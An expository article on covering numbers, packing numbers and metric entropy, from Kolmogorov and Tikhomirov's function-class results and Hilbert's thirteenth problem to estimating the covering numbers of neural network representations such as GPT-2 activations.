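# Covering numbers and metric entropy as measures of what a learning system can represent and retain

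## Covering numbers, packing numbers and metric entropy

Anything that stores, transmits or recognises things does so with limited precision, which limits how many it can tell apart. A thermometer that shows whole degrees from 0 to 100 has 101 readings, although temperature takes infinitely many values. The covering number extends this count to any set with a notion of distance. It is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain the set. Its base-2 logarithm, the metric entropy, is measured in bits. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*, used such counts to measure the size of classes of functions. Machine learning researchers now apply them to the functions a neural network can compute, to the internal activations it produces, and to the question of how much a network of fixed size can learn before new learning displaces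 old.

### Coverings and packings

A metric space is a set of points together with a distance ρ(x, y) between any two of them. The distance is the same in both directions, is zero only when x and y are the same point, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. The points may be numbers, vectors, images or whole functions. The ball of radius ε around a centre c is the set of points at distance ε or less from c. Its shape depends on the distance used. In the plane, the ball is a disc under ordinary distance, but a square of side 2ε if the distance between two points is the larger of their two coordinate differences.

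An ε-covering of a set K is a collection of balls of radius ε whose union contains K, and the covering number N(ε) is the number of balls in the smallest such collection. The radius ε is the resolution, meaning that two points closer than ε count as the same.

Authors differ on where the centres of the balls may lie. Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory*, require them to belong to K. Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2021), in *Lipschitz widths*, allow centres anywhere in the surrounding space and call the stricter version the inner covering number. For example, one ball of radius 0.5 covers the two-point set {0, 1} if its centre may sit at 0.5, but two balls are needed if the centres must belong to the set. The inner covering number can also fall when a set grows. Adding the point 0.5 to {0, 1} reduces it from two to one. Below, N(ε) allows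 centres anywhere. The choice matters little, because any ball of radius ε that meets K fits inside a ball of radius 2ε centred on a point of K, so the two conventions differ by at most a factor of two in the radius.

Packing approaches the same set from the other side. The packing number M(ε) is the largest number of points in K that lie pairwise more than ε apart. Covering and packing numbers bound each other:

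M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The left-hand inequality holds because two points in the same ball of radius ε are each within ε of its centre, and so within 2ε of each other. If a collection of points in K are all more than 2ε apart, each ball in a covering of K by balls of radius ε contains at most one of them, so there are at least as many balls as points. For the right-hand inequality, consider a largest collection of points in K that are all more than ε apart. Every other point of K is within ε of some member, since otherwise it could be added to the collection. Balls of radius ε around the members therefore cover K.

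This makes the covering number much easier to estimate, because any covering gives an upper bound on N(ε) and any packing gives a lower one. The argument also shows how to construct a covering. If we pick points of K one at a time, each more than ε away from all the earlier ones, until no such point remains, the chosen points are the centres of a covering.

### From counts to bits

Metric entropy is log₂ N(ε). Rounded up, it is the number of bits needed to record any point of K with error at most ε, as Elbrächter and colleagues explain. If the balls of a smallest covering are numbered, a point can be recorded as the number of a ball that contains it and recovered as that ball's centre. No scheme with the same error bound can use fewer bits, because m bits can distinguish at most 2^m centres, and every point of K can lie within ε of one of these only if 2^m is at least N(ε).

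One can also fix the number of bits, m, and find the smallest possible error. The entropy number is the infimum of the radii at which 2^m balls cover K. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, prove that it equals the best worst-case error that any encoding method can achieve with m bits. Their proof uses the argument just given in both directions. If a decoder's worst error over K is r, balls of radius r around its 2^m possible outputs cover K, so r cannot be less than the entropy number. Conversely, a decoder whose outputs are the centres of 2^m balls covering K can have a worst-case error arbitrarily close to the entropy number if the covering is chosen well.

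Metric entropy is a worst-case measure, because a covering has to reach every point of K, including points that almost never occur. Kolmogorov also defined a probabilistic counterpart, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes as the least Shannon information that a random approximation can carry about a random point while keeping the mean squared distance between them within ε². A system that only has to do well on average can need fewer bits than the metric entropy of everything it might encounter.

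Sources use these terms differently. The logarithm of the packing number, log₂ M(ε), is the ε-capacity, but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines ε-capacity using disjoint balls of radius ε that lie wholly inside the set. In an ordinary vector space, the centres of such balls are more than 2ε apart, so there are at most M(2ε) of them. The Encyclopedia also calls log₂ N(ε) the "ε-entropy" or "metric entropy", while Mao and Xu use "metric entropy" for the entropy number, which is a distance, not a number of bits.

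A more serious confusion comes from the theory of dynamical systems, where "metric entropy" means something unrelated, the rate at which a repeatedly applied transformation produces new information. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Entropy theory of a dynamical system*, defines it as a supremum over all finite partitions of the space into measurable pieces, and Koro (2013), in *metric entropy*, lists "measure theoretic entropy" as a synonym. The definition doesn't involve a resolution ε. For example, the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and discards the whole part has a dynamical entropy of one bit per step. The metric entropy of the interval in the covering-number sense depends on ε and has nothing to do with the map.

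### A segment, a cube and a ball

On a line, a ball of radius ε is an interval of length 2ε, so covering a segment of length L takes L/(2ε) balls, rounded up. A one-metre segment at a resolution of one centimetre therefore takes 50 balls. Since log₂ 50 is about 5.6, six bits are enough to name any position to within a centimetre. Halving ε doubles the number of balls and adds one bit. At most 50 points fit on the segment with gaps of more than two centimetres, and at most 100 with gaps of more than one, so the packing numbers satisfy the inequality.

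The cube [0,1]^d consists of all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. If distance is the largest coordinate difference, a ball of radius ε is a cube of side 2ε. A grid of these balls covers [0,1]^d, and N(ε) is the covering number of the segment [0,1] raised to the power d. At ε = 0.01, the cover needs 50 balls for d = 1, 2,500 for d = 2, 125,000 for d = 3 and about 9.8 × 10^16 for d = 10. The corresponding metric entropies are 5.6, 11.3, 16.9 and 56.4 bits.

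These numbers depend on the distance as well as on the set. With the largest-difference distance and ε = 0.5, a single ball covers the ten-dimensional cube. With Euclidean distance, a ball of radius 0.5 fills only about 0.25% of the cube's volume, so any covering needs at least 402 balls. A low-dimensional set can also need many balls. Mao and Xu point out that a long enough segment is harder to encode than a cube of many dimensions. At ε = 0.01, a segment would have to be about 2 × 10^15 units long to match the ten-dimensional cube, but the definitions allow this.

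For the unit ball in d dimensions, the set of vectors of length at most 1, an exact count is out of reach in general. Comparing volumes gives bounds that are good enough for most purposes:

(1/ε)^d ≤ N(ε) ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d.

Shrinking a ball by a factor ε multiplies its volume by ε^d. If N balls of radius ε cover the unit ball, their total volume is at least that of the unit ball, so N·ε^d ≥ 1, which gives the lower bound N ≥ (1/ε)^d. For the upper bound, take a largest packing, with M(ε) points more than ε apart. Balls of radius ε/2 around these points do not touch, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Their total volume is therefore at most that of the larger ball, so M(ε)·(ε/2)^d ≤ (1 + ε/2)^d, or M(ε) ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d. Since N(ε) ≤ M(ε), the same bound holds for N(ε).

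| Dimension d | Resolution ε | Number of balls, between | Metric entropy in bits, between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1,024 and 9.8 million | 10 and 23 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.05 million and 3.5 billion | 20 and 32 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.05 million and 9.5 × 10^13 | 20 and 46 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 × 10^30 and 7.9 × 10^69 | 100 and 232 |

In the first row, the upper bound on the count is already more than 9,000 times the lower bound. In bits, it is about 2.3 times the lower bound, and at ε = 0.5 that ratio is the same for every d. The number of distinguishable points grows exponentially with dimension, while the number of bits needed to identify one of them grows only in proportion to dimension. The same hundred-dimensional set can therefore seem inexhaustible when described by its count and no bigger than a very small file when described by the logarithm.

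Some sets have infinite covering numbers. In a space with infinitely many coordinates, the vectors with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0 all belong to the unit ball, and any two of them are about 1.41 apart. So M(1.4) is infinite, and by the inequality N(0.7) is infinite too. A set is called totally bounded when N(ε) is finite for every ε > 0, and metric entropy is informative only for such sets. Functions behave like vectors with infinitely many coordinates, so a set of functions needs some further restriction, such as smoothness, to be totally bounded.

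### Networks and what they keep

A neural network transforms its input in layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Between layers, a fixed nonlinear function acts on each coordinate; in many networks it replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. A representation is the vector of activations that the trained network assigns to an input at a chosen layer, and its width is the number of its coordinates. The width can be much smaller than the number of parameters. A layer that turns one vector of width 512 into another has 512 × 512 weights and 512 biases, or 262,656 parameters, but the representation it outputs has only 512 coordinates. Covering numbers can be defined for the set of representations just as for a cube or a ball.

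Distances between vectors change as the vectors pass through a network. A map is Lipschitz with constant γ if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than a factor of γ. Such a map turns a covering at resolution ε into a covering of the image at resolution γε, because the image of each ball lies within γε of the image of its centre. Covering the image at resolution γε therefore takes no more balls than covering the original set at resolution ε. The constant doesn't limit how much the map can shrink distances, and a map that sends every input to the same point is Lipschitz with constant zero.

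Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data without full access to the earlier ones. Its best-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. One common explanation is that the model has run out of capacity, but "capacity" can mean at least three different things.

Capacity can mean the number of distinguishable states in a representation, measured by the packing number of the set of activations or by its logarithm, the ε-capacity. This depends on the geometry of the activations and on how finely later layers or an outside observer can distinguish them. Capacity can also mean bits of storage, which is the number of parameters times the precision of each. At 16 bits per parameter, the layer above occupies about 4.2 million bits. Finally, it can mean the variety of functions the model can compute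 across all values of its parameters. Covering numbers also measure this variety, with functions as the points. Other measures of it are the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random signs.

A model whose parameters occupy B bits can compute at most 2^B different functions, so the metric entropy of the set of those functions never exceeds B, at any resolution. It may be much lower, because many settings of the parameters compute the same function. For example, reordering the units of a 512-unit hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. There are 512! such orderings, so this redundancy alone can account for about 3,900 bits of the difference.

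The number of parameters limits the length of a code only if the parameters have bounded ranges, finite precision or some regularity in how they determine the function. Mao and Xu describe a family of formulas, built from cosines and rounding, that has just three real parameters and comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on the interval [0,1]. This is possible only because a real number can carry unlimited information in its digits. If each of the three parameters is stored in 32 bits, the family contains at most 2^96 functions. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also assumes bounded precision when it estimates that the covering entropy of a stable model with P parameters is at most about P·log(1/ε).

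The number of distinguishable states is even less closely tied to the number of parameters or the number of functions a network can compute. A layer that copies its input unchanged has no trained parameters and computes exactly one function, yet all inputs that were distinguishable remain so. A network with billions of parameters can map every input to the same vector, which leaves only one distinguishable state at any resolution.

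## Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov on the size of function classes

In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and his students studied sets of functions whose covering numbers are kept finite by smoothness and other restrictions. They worked out how fast these numbers grow as ε shrinks. They came to the question through a problem about equations.

### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked whether the general equation of degree seven can be solved using only functions of two variables. Standard substitutions reduce this equation to one with three free coefficients, so its solution is a function of three variables. Solving it with two-variable functions means feeding the outputs of some into others, an operation called superposition. For example, xy + z depends on three variables, but it is a superposition of multiplication and addition, which each take two.

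The answer to Hilbert's thirteenth problem depends on which functions are allowed as building blocks. Vitushkin (2004), in *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions*, takes the problem to be about algebraic functions and describes that version as still open. Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, states it for continuous functions and says Hilbert conjectured that some continuous function of three variables cannot be built from continuous functions of two variables.

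In 1954 Anatoli Vitushkin, then a student of Kolmogorov, published a proof that some smooth functions of several variables are not superpositions of comparably smooth functions of fewer variables. Kolmogorov simplified part of the proof in a 1955 note by estimating how many points each class of functions needs in an ε-net, the set of centres of a covering. If one class needs far more points than another, superpositions of functions from the second cannot produce every function in the first. A 1956 note then defined ε-entropy for all totally bounded metric spaces.

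Kolmogorov had also been reading Claude Shannon, whose 1948 paper founded information theory. In an October 1956 lecture on the transmission of information, Kolmogorov (1958) used tabulating continuous functions as a typical example of converting information from one form to another. A printed table holds finitely many digits, from which a reader has to recover the function to a stated accuracy. The metric entropy of a class of functions at that accuracy is the smallest number of binary digits that is enough for any function in the class.

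Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's 84-page survey reached its journal in December 1958. It organised results that they, Babenko, Vitushkin and Erokhin had published since 1954, and added new ones by Tikhomirov and Vladimir Arnold.

Later papers differ on who introduced ε-entropy. *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* (2018) credits Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov jointly. *Pluripolarity of manifolds* (2007) names only Kolmogorov, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces the definition to the 1956 note. Finski (2026), in *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions*, adds that Kolmogorov built on earlier work by Pontryagin and Schnirelmann. Judging by the dates, the definition is probably Kolmogorov's alone. The name also predates the survey, since Tikhomirov used "ε-entropy" in the title of a 1957 paper. The survey contributed a systematic theory of ε-entropy and ε-capacity together,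 with the growth rates worked out class by class.

### Covering the Lipschitz functions

One class simple enough to count exactly contains every function f on [0,1] with f(0) = 0 and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y. The graph of such a function starts at the origin and never rises or falls more steeply than 45 degrees. The distance between two functions is the largest vertical gap between their graphs. Let ε = 0.1.

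We divide [0,1] into ten intervals of length 0.1. The centres of the covering are paths that stay at zero on the first interval and then rise with slope 1 or fall with slope −1 across each of the other nine. There are 2^9 = 512 such paths, all in the class.

Every f in the class lies within 0.1 of one of these paths, which we can construct from left to right. On the first interval, f stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so it is within 0.1 of the path. Suppose that at the start of a later interval the path is at height p and f is within 0.1 of it. If f is at least p at the end of the interval, the path goes up to p + 0.1, and otherwise it goes down to p − 0.1.

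When the path goes up, it climbs at the greatest slope f is allowed, so the difference "f minus path" cannot increase during the interval. The difference starts at 0.1 or less, so it stays at 0.1 or less. At the end of the interval, f is at least p and the path is at p + 0.1, so the difference is at least −0.1. Since it never increased, it was at least −0.1 throughout the interval. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the downward case. The path therefore stays within 0.1 of f on all of [0,1], and N(0.1) ≤ 512.

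The nine choices also encode the function. With 1 for up and 0 for down, the function x/2 gets the code 111011101. The decoder draws the corresponding path, which stays within 0.1 of x/2.

The lower bound uses the paths that start at zero and have slope 1 or −1 on each of nine intervals of length 1/9 that divide [0,1]. There are again 512. Any two of them coincide until the first interval on which one rises and the other falls, and at the end of that interval they are 2/9, or about 0.22, apart. The class therefore contains 512 functions that are pairwise more than 0.2 apart, so N(0.1) is at least 512 by the inequality M(2ε) ≤ N(ε). The covering number is then exactly 512, and the metric entropy is 9 bits.

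The same argument works whenever 1/ε is a whole number of at least 2, and gives

log₂ N(ε) = 1/ε − 1.

At ε = 0.01, the class needs 99 bits. If the functions may start at any height between −B and B, the code must also include the starting height, which takes roughly log₂(B/ε) more bits.

A cruder covering gives the same order of growth. Clements (1963), in *Entropies of Sets of Functions of Bounded Variation*, rounds a function's values down at grid points. For Lipschitz functions on a grid of step ε, consecutive rounded values differ by at most one unit, so each step has three possible outcomes and takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. The paths take one bit per step because they do not record whether the function stayed roughly level.

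### Rates of growth

Specifying a Lipschitz function to within ε takes about one bit for each interval of length ε. Smoother functions need fewer bits because the pieces can be longer. Suppose that a function on the d-dimensional cube has bounded derivatives up to order s. On a small cube of side h, a Taylor polynomial of degree s − 1 approximates it with an error of order h^s. An error of ε therefore allows h to be of order ε^(1/s), which gives about (1/ε)^(d/s) small cubes. Neighbouring polynomials have to nearly agree, so each one after the first takes only a bounded number of bits. The total is of order (1/ε)^(d/s).

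No covering is essentially better. Some functions in the class have a small smooth bump, pointing up or down, on each of the small cubes of side h. The derivative bound allows the bumps a height of order h^s, which is of order ε, so two functions that differ in the direction of any bump are distinguishable. There are about (1/ε)^(d/s) bumps whose directions can be chosen independently, so identifying one of these functions takes that many bits.

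Analytic functions, which equal their own power series, need far fewer bits. Suppose a function of one complex variable is analytic and bounded by 1 on a disc of radius R > 1, and we need its values only on the disc of radius 1. The coefficient of the k-th power is at most R^(−k), so only the first log(1/ε)/log R or so coefficients matter at resolution ε. Each takes at most about 2 log₂(1/ε) bits, because a complex number has a real and an imaginary part, and the later ones take fewer because they are smaller. The total has leading term (log₂(1/ε))²/log₂ R. For R = 2 and ε = 2^(−10), or about 0.001, this term is 100 bits, while the Lipschitz functions in the previous example need 1,023 bits at the same resolution. In d variables, the number of relevant coefficients grows as the d-th power of log(1/ε), and the entropy grows as the (d + 1)-th power.

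| Set | Order of the metric entropy | Effect of halving ε, when ε is small |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded set with d dimensions, such as a ball | d·log(1/ε) | adds about d bits |
| Analytic functions of d variables, bounded on a larger region | (log(1/ε))^(d+1) | increases it by a percentage that falls towards zero |
| Functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives | (1/ε)^(d/s) | multiplies it by about 2^(d/s) |
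| Lipschitz functions of one variable (d = s = 1) | 1/ε | doubles it |

In the first row, the number of dimensions only multiplies the number of bits needed for extra precision, while in the third it appears in the exponent. Ignoring the constant factor, functions of ten variables with one derivative need on the order of 10^10 bits at ε = 0.1. With ten derivatives, the exponent falls from 10 to 1, and the functions need on the order of 10 bits.

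The table's ranking holds only for small enough ε. With d = 3 and ε = 0.001, the fourth power of log₂(1/ε) is about 9,900, while (1/ε)^(3/3) is only 1,000, although analyticity is the stronger condition. At practical resolutions the constants can determine which class is larger, and they are hard to find. For analytic functions, Bandtlow and Nivoche (2019), in *New solution of a problem of Kolmogorov on width asymptotics*, credit Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov with the power d + 1. It remained open whether the entropy divided by that power of log(1/ε) tends to a limit. Babenko and Erokhin settled the one-variable case in the late 1950s. The proof for several variables was completed only in 2004, when Nivoche proved a conjecture that Zakharyuta's earlier argument depended on. Finski has since extended the result from domains in ordinary complex space to domains in Stein manifolds, a wider family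 of curved spaces.

Conditions other than smoothness give other rates. One is a bound on a function's total variation, the sum of all its rises and falls. If the distance is the largest vertical gap between two graphs, this class isn't totally bounded. Clements gives the example of the ramps nx, cut off at height 1. Any two ramps with n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are at least 0.5 apart somewhere. If the distance is the area between the graphs, the metric entropy is of order 1/ε, as *Covering numbers for bounded variation functions* reports.

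Clements also counts curves inside an n-dimensional cube, treating two curves as close if every point of each lies near some point of the other. The set of all continuous curves in the cube has metric entropy of order (1/ε)^n. Restricting the set to curves of length at most L reduces the entropy to order 1/ε for every n.

### What the exponent d/s settles

These rates are enough to prove Vitushkin's result. Take a fixed scheme for building a function of three variables from functions of two, such as

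f(x, y, z) = g(h(x, y), k(y, z)),

and suppose that g, h and k have first derivatives bounded by A. If we replace each of the three by an approximation with error at most δ, the inputs to g move by at most δ each, which changes its output by at most 2Aδ. The error in g itself adds at most δ. So f changes by at most (2A + 1)δ, and coverings of the three component classes combine into a covering of everything the scheme can produce. The metric entropy of that set at resolution (2A + 1)δ is at most the sum of the three component entropies at resolution δ.

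If each component is a function of two variables with one bounded derivative, it contributes on the order of (1/ε)² bits, so a scheme with m components produces a class with entropy at most a constant times m·(1/ε)². The class of functions of three variables with one bounded derivative has entropy of order (1/ε)³. For fixed m, this exceeds the scheme's entropy once ε is small enough, so the scheme misses some of these functions.

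There are only countably many schemes, and it is enough to consider whole-number values of A. Each pair of a scheme and a value of A produces a closed set that contains no ball of the target class, because even a small ball of that class has entropy of order (1/ε)³. By Baire's category theorem, countably many such sets cannot fill the class, so at least one function in it escapes every scheme.

The argument works for any number of variables and derivatives. If d/s is greater than d′/s′, some function of d variables with s derivatives is not a superposition of functions of d′ variables with s′ derivatives. Because the argument compares these ratios, having more variables is not enough. Three variables with three derivatives give the same exponent as two variables with two, so the argument proves nothing in that case. Marchenkov (2013), in *Interpolation and Superpositions of Multivariate Continuous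 Functions*, derives Vitushkin's results without counting, by interpolating functions at widely spaced points.

For functions that are merely continuous, the conclusion is the opposite. Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that functions of three variables suffice to build every continuous function of more variables. In 1957 Arnold, still an undergraduate, reduced three variables to two, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture in its continuous form. Kolmogorov then showed that continuous functions of one variable, together with addition, are enough:

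f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p ψ_qp(x_p) ), with q running from 0 to 2n and p from 1 to n.

For three variables the formula uses seven outer functions Φ and 21 inner functions ψ. It doesn't contradict Vitushkin's result, because the covering argument needed a bound on how much g can magnify a small error in its input, and continuity alone doesn't provide one. The same argument shows that the one-variable functions cannot all be continuously differentiable for every smooth f, since the target class would have exponent n and the components only exponent 1.

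### Worst case and average case

Shannon's theory also represents continuous signals by finite codes, but it starts from a random source. Kolmogorov's probabilistic counterpart of metric entropy is Shannon's rate–distortion function R(D), where D = ε² is the permitted mean squared error. R(D) is the minimum mutual information, the average number of bits the reproduction gives about the signal, for which the error stays within D. Coding many independent signals together can achieve a rate close to R(D) bits per signal.

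*Data Compression and Harmonic Analysis* (Donoho, Vetterli and colleagues, 1998) compares Shannon's theory with Kolmogorov's. Shannon's codebook corresponds to Kolmogorov's ε-net, and both theories measure the length of an index into a finite list. Shannon averages the error over random signals, while Kolmogorov takes the maximum error over the whole class. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1965), Kolmogorov discusses ε-entropy under the "combinatorial" approach, which counts possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

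If a source always produces points of a set K, replacing each point by the nearest centre of a covering keeps every error within ε, so the rate R(ε²) is at most the worst-case count log₂ N(ε). The gap can be infinite, as it is for a Gaussian random number with variance 1. The number can take any real value, and no finite number of intervals of length 2ε covers the real line, but its rate at D = 0.01 is only ½ log₂ 100, or about 3.3 bits.

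Gaussian processes have an explicit formula. The random function is split into independent components with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For a given level θ, the code ignores components with variance below θ and reproduces each of the others with mean squared error θ, using ½ log₂(λ/θ) bits for a component with variance λ. The level is set so that the errors, including the variances of the ignored components, add up to D. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls this Pinsker's theorem, while Donoho and colleagues write that Kolmogorov first published the formula in 1956 and that Shannon probably knew it earlier.

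Brownian motion pinned to zero at both ends of [0,1], for example, has sine waves as its components, and the k-th has variance 1/(πk)². For a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the code keeps the first 20 frequencies and the rate is about 25 bits. Halving the error requires about four times as many frequencies, so the rate at error ε grows as (1/ε)². The metric entropy of functions that vanish at zero and satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^(1/2), which are about as rough as Brownian paths, grows at the same order.

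Donoho and colleagues describe a more exact correspondence for periodic functions whose derivative of a given order has a bounded mean square. There is a Gaussian process whose paths satisfy the bound with high probability and whose Shannon rate matches the metric entropy of the class. In this case, Kolmogorov's metric entropy is Shannon's rate for the hardest source compatible with the smoothness condition. They add that almost nothing useful can be said about the structure of the best ε-net for function classes in general, and that metric entropy theory has no counterpart of mutual information from which to calculate the net's size.

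### Lorentz, Birman and Solomyak

George Lorentz, who taught Clements at Syracuse University, linked these counts to approximation theory in his survey *Metric entropy and approximation* (1966). A year later, Mikhail Birman and Mikhail Solomyak extended the smoothness rate to Sobolev classes, where derivatives are bounded only on average and may be large in places. They divided the cube into unequal pieces, smaller where the function varies more, and fitted a polynomial on each. The exponent is still d/s, even when the distance between functions is also measured as an average, provided s is large enough for the class to be totally bounded in that distance. Learning theorists often need this version because they usually measure a predictor's error as an average over data.

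## The covering number of a learned representation

A smoothness condition determines exactly which functions belong to a class, so Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov could calculate metric entropies by proof alone. No such condition defines the set of activations a trained network produces, so finding out how many are distinguishable usually means running the network on examples and counting.

### From a network to a set of points

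GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. The smallest version has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 coordinates. To define a covering number, we choose a layer, a set of inputs, such as 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and which token's vector to record. Researchers often choose the last token, because the model computes each vector only from the tokens up to that point, so only the last vector can reflect the whole passage. This gives 10,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, which have a covering number once we fix a distance and a resolution ε.

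The covering number of GPT-2 is defined only for a given set of inputs. Legal contracts and nursery rhymes will generally have different covering numbers in the same layer. The set can also grow over time. *The Urysohn Ladder* (Li, 2025) treats a learner's experience as a lengthening curve and includes GPT-2 among its test models.

The usual distance between representations is Euclidean. Many researchers prefer cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, but the corresponding distance, one minus the cosine, violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from each vector to the next is 0.29, but the distance from the first to the last is 1. The angle between vectors does satisfy the inequality. A third option is the length of the shortest path that stays inside the set of representations.

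### A circle and a coil

Suppose the inputs differ only in something cyclical, such as the time of day, and their activations form a circle of radius 10 in a plane of the 768-dimensional space. At ε = 0.1, the longest arc a ball can cover has ends 0.2 apart. Covering the circle takes 315 such arcs, so the metric entropy is 8.3 bits. A solid ball of radius 10 in the same space needs at least 5,100 bits at this resolution. The circle doesn't extend into the other 766 directions, so they don't add to its covering number.

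For a smooth surface of intrinsic dimension k and volume V (length if k = 1, area if k = 2),

N(ε) ≈ C_k · V / ε^k.

The constant C_k depends only on k. It is 1/2 for a curve and about 0.385 for a two-dimensional surface. The law holds because a small ball centred on the surface cuts out a nearly flat piece, whose volume is proportional to ε^k. In logarithms,

log₂ N(ε) ≈ k · log₂(1/ε) + log₂ V + log₂ C_k.

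The metric entropy of the surface is a straight line when plotted against log₂(1/ε). Its slope is the surface's dimension, and its height depends on the surface's volume. *Parametric Electromagnetic Information* (Migliore, 2026) states that this holds only if ε is small compared with the radius of the widest tube that fits around the surface without intersecting itself. Tight bends and close folds reduce that radius.

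A coil shows what happens otherwise. Let the activations trace the curve

(10 cos t, 10 sin t, ½ cos 100t, ½ sin 100t, 0, …, 0),

which follows the same circle while making 100 small turns in two further directions. It is 320 units long, against 63 for the circle, and at ε = 0.1 it needs about 1,600 balls. At ε = 1 the law predicts 160, but the true number is between 32 and 37, because each ball swallows whole turns. The plain circle needs 32. As ε falls from 1 to 0.1, the coil's count grows by a factor of 43 to 50, which corresponds to a slope of between 1.6 and 1.7. Anyone who measured only at these two resolutions would think the curve was closer to a surface.

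Covering the curve takes 161 balls at ε = 1 if distance is measured along it. Points on neighbouring turns are 3.2 apart along the curve but only about 0.6 apart in a straight line. The next layer receives only the vectors, and it cannot separate points that are close in a straight line unless it stretches distances a great deal. Euclidean distance is therefore probably the better guide to what later layers can distinguish.

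The circle is covered by 315 balls of radius 0.1, so by the covering rule for Lipschitz maps, 315 balls of radius 0.3 cover its image under a layer with constant 3. The constants multiply from layer to layer, so after ten such layers the rule guarantees only a cover by 315 balls of radius 5,905, which may well be larger than the whole set. In a language model, the rule applies to the vectors of all the tokens taken together, because the last token's vector at each layer depends on earlier tokens as well as on its own vector at the layer before. Passages of equal length that end in the same word all have the same last-token vector before the first layer, so one ball covers those vectors, but covering the last-token vectors at a later layer can take thousands of balls.

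### What the resolution has to mean

In a network that replaces negative values with zero, multiplying the weights and biases that feed a hidden layer by a positive number c multiplies the layer's activations by c. Dividing the next layer's weights by c then leaves the network's function unchanged, but the hidden layer's covering number at resolution ε becomes what it was at ε/c. With c = 10, the circle needs 3,142 balls of radius 0.1 instead of 315. With c = 1/100, it needs one. A covering number at ε = 0.1 is therefore informative only if we know how a difference of 0.1 in the activations affects the rest of the network.

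Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, argues that a measurement can describe the function a model computes only if it stays the same whenever we rewrite the model without changing that function. One such rewriting rotates the activations and undoes the rotation in the adjacent weights. Rotation preserves distances, so it leaves Euclidean covering numbers unchanged, but it generally changes covering numbers based on the largest coordinate difference. Karasan tested a common method that counts the significant directions in a set of activations by comparing them with a copy whose values have been shuffled within each coordinate. In one test, rotation changed the count for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, even though the variances along the principal directions stayed exactly the same.

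Rescaling doesn't change the covering number if ε is based on the precision the next layer needs. If that layer stretches distances by at most L, and the rest of the network can tolerate an error of δ in its output, then ε = δ/L is fine enough. Multiplying the activations by c divides L by c, so ε grows by a factor of c and N(ε) stays the same. Dividing all distances by the typical length of an activation vector also works if every unit has the same scale factor. But each hidden unit can have its own factor, which would turn the circle into an ellipse, and no single correction to ε can undo that. We can avoid this problem by measuring the distance between activations x and y by the change they cause in the next layer, ‖W(x − y)‖, where W is that layer's weight matrix, because the factors in W cancel those in the activations.

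Noise can also set the scale ε. For measurements of electromagnetic fields, Migliore sets ε at about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise. At that scale, a receiver confuses two states 2ε apart about one time in a thousand. Rounding can set the scale in a similar way for a network on digital hardware.

At the last layer of a language model, the distance can come from the predictions themselves. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final vector h by a matrix W with one row per token, and converts the scores into probabilities p. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses the Fisher information metric, in which a small displacement δ has length √(δᵀGδ), with

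G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

If there are only two tokens, with rows w₁ and w₂, and the first has probability p, this length is √(p(1 − p)) · |(w₁ − w₂)·δ|. A displacement that leaves the difference between the two scores unchanged has length zero. Any other displacement is about five times as long when p = 0.5 as when p = 0.99. With this length, the covering number counts distinguishable predictions. That count suits the final layer, which is used only to predict the next token, better than earlier layers, whose vectors also feed into the processing of later tokens.

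### Counting by a greedy net

Finding the exact numbers for a large sample is usually hopeless. Kégl, in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Packing Numbers*, points out that computing a packing number is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The lecture notes *Clustering in metric spaces* (2013) describe a simple approximation, the farthest-first traversal:

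1. Make any sample the first centre.
2. Find the sample whose distance to its nearest centre is largest.
3. If that distance exceeds ε, make this sample a new centre and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Let T be the number of centres at the end. Balls around them cover the sample, so T ≥ N(ε), and the centres are all more than ε apart, so T ≤ M(ε). Since M(ε) ≤ N(ε/2), we have

N(ε) ≤ T ≤ M(ε) ≤ N(ε/2).

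If the sample is the whole numbers from 0 to 8 and the algorithm starts at 0, it adds 8, then 4, then 2 and 6. At ε = 1 it stops with five centres, although three balls centred at 1, 4 and 7 would cover the sample. The packing number is 5, so the greedy count is as high as it can be here.

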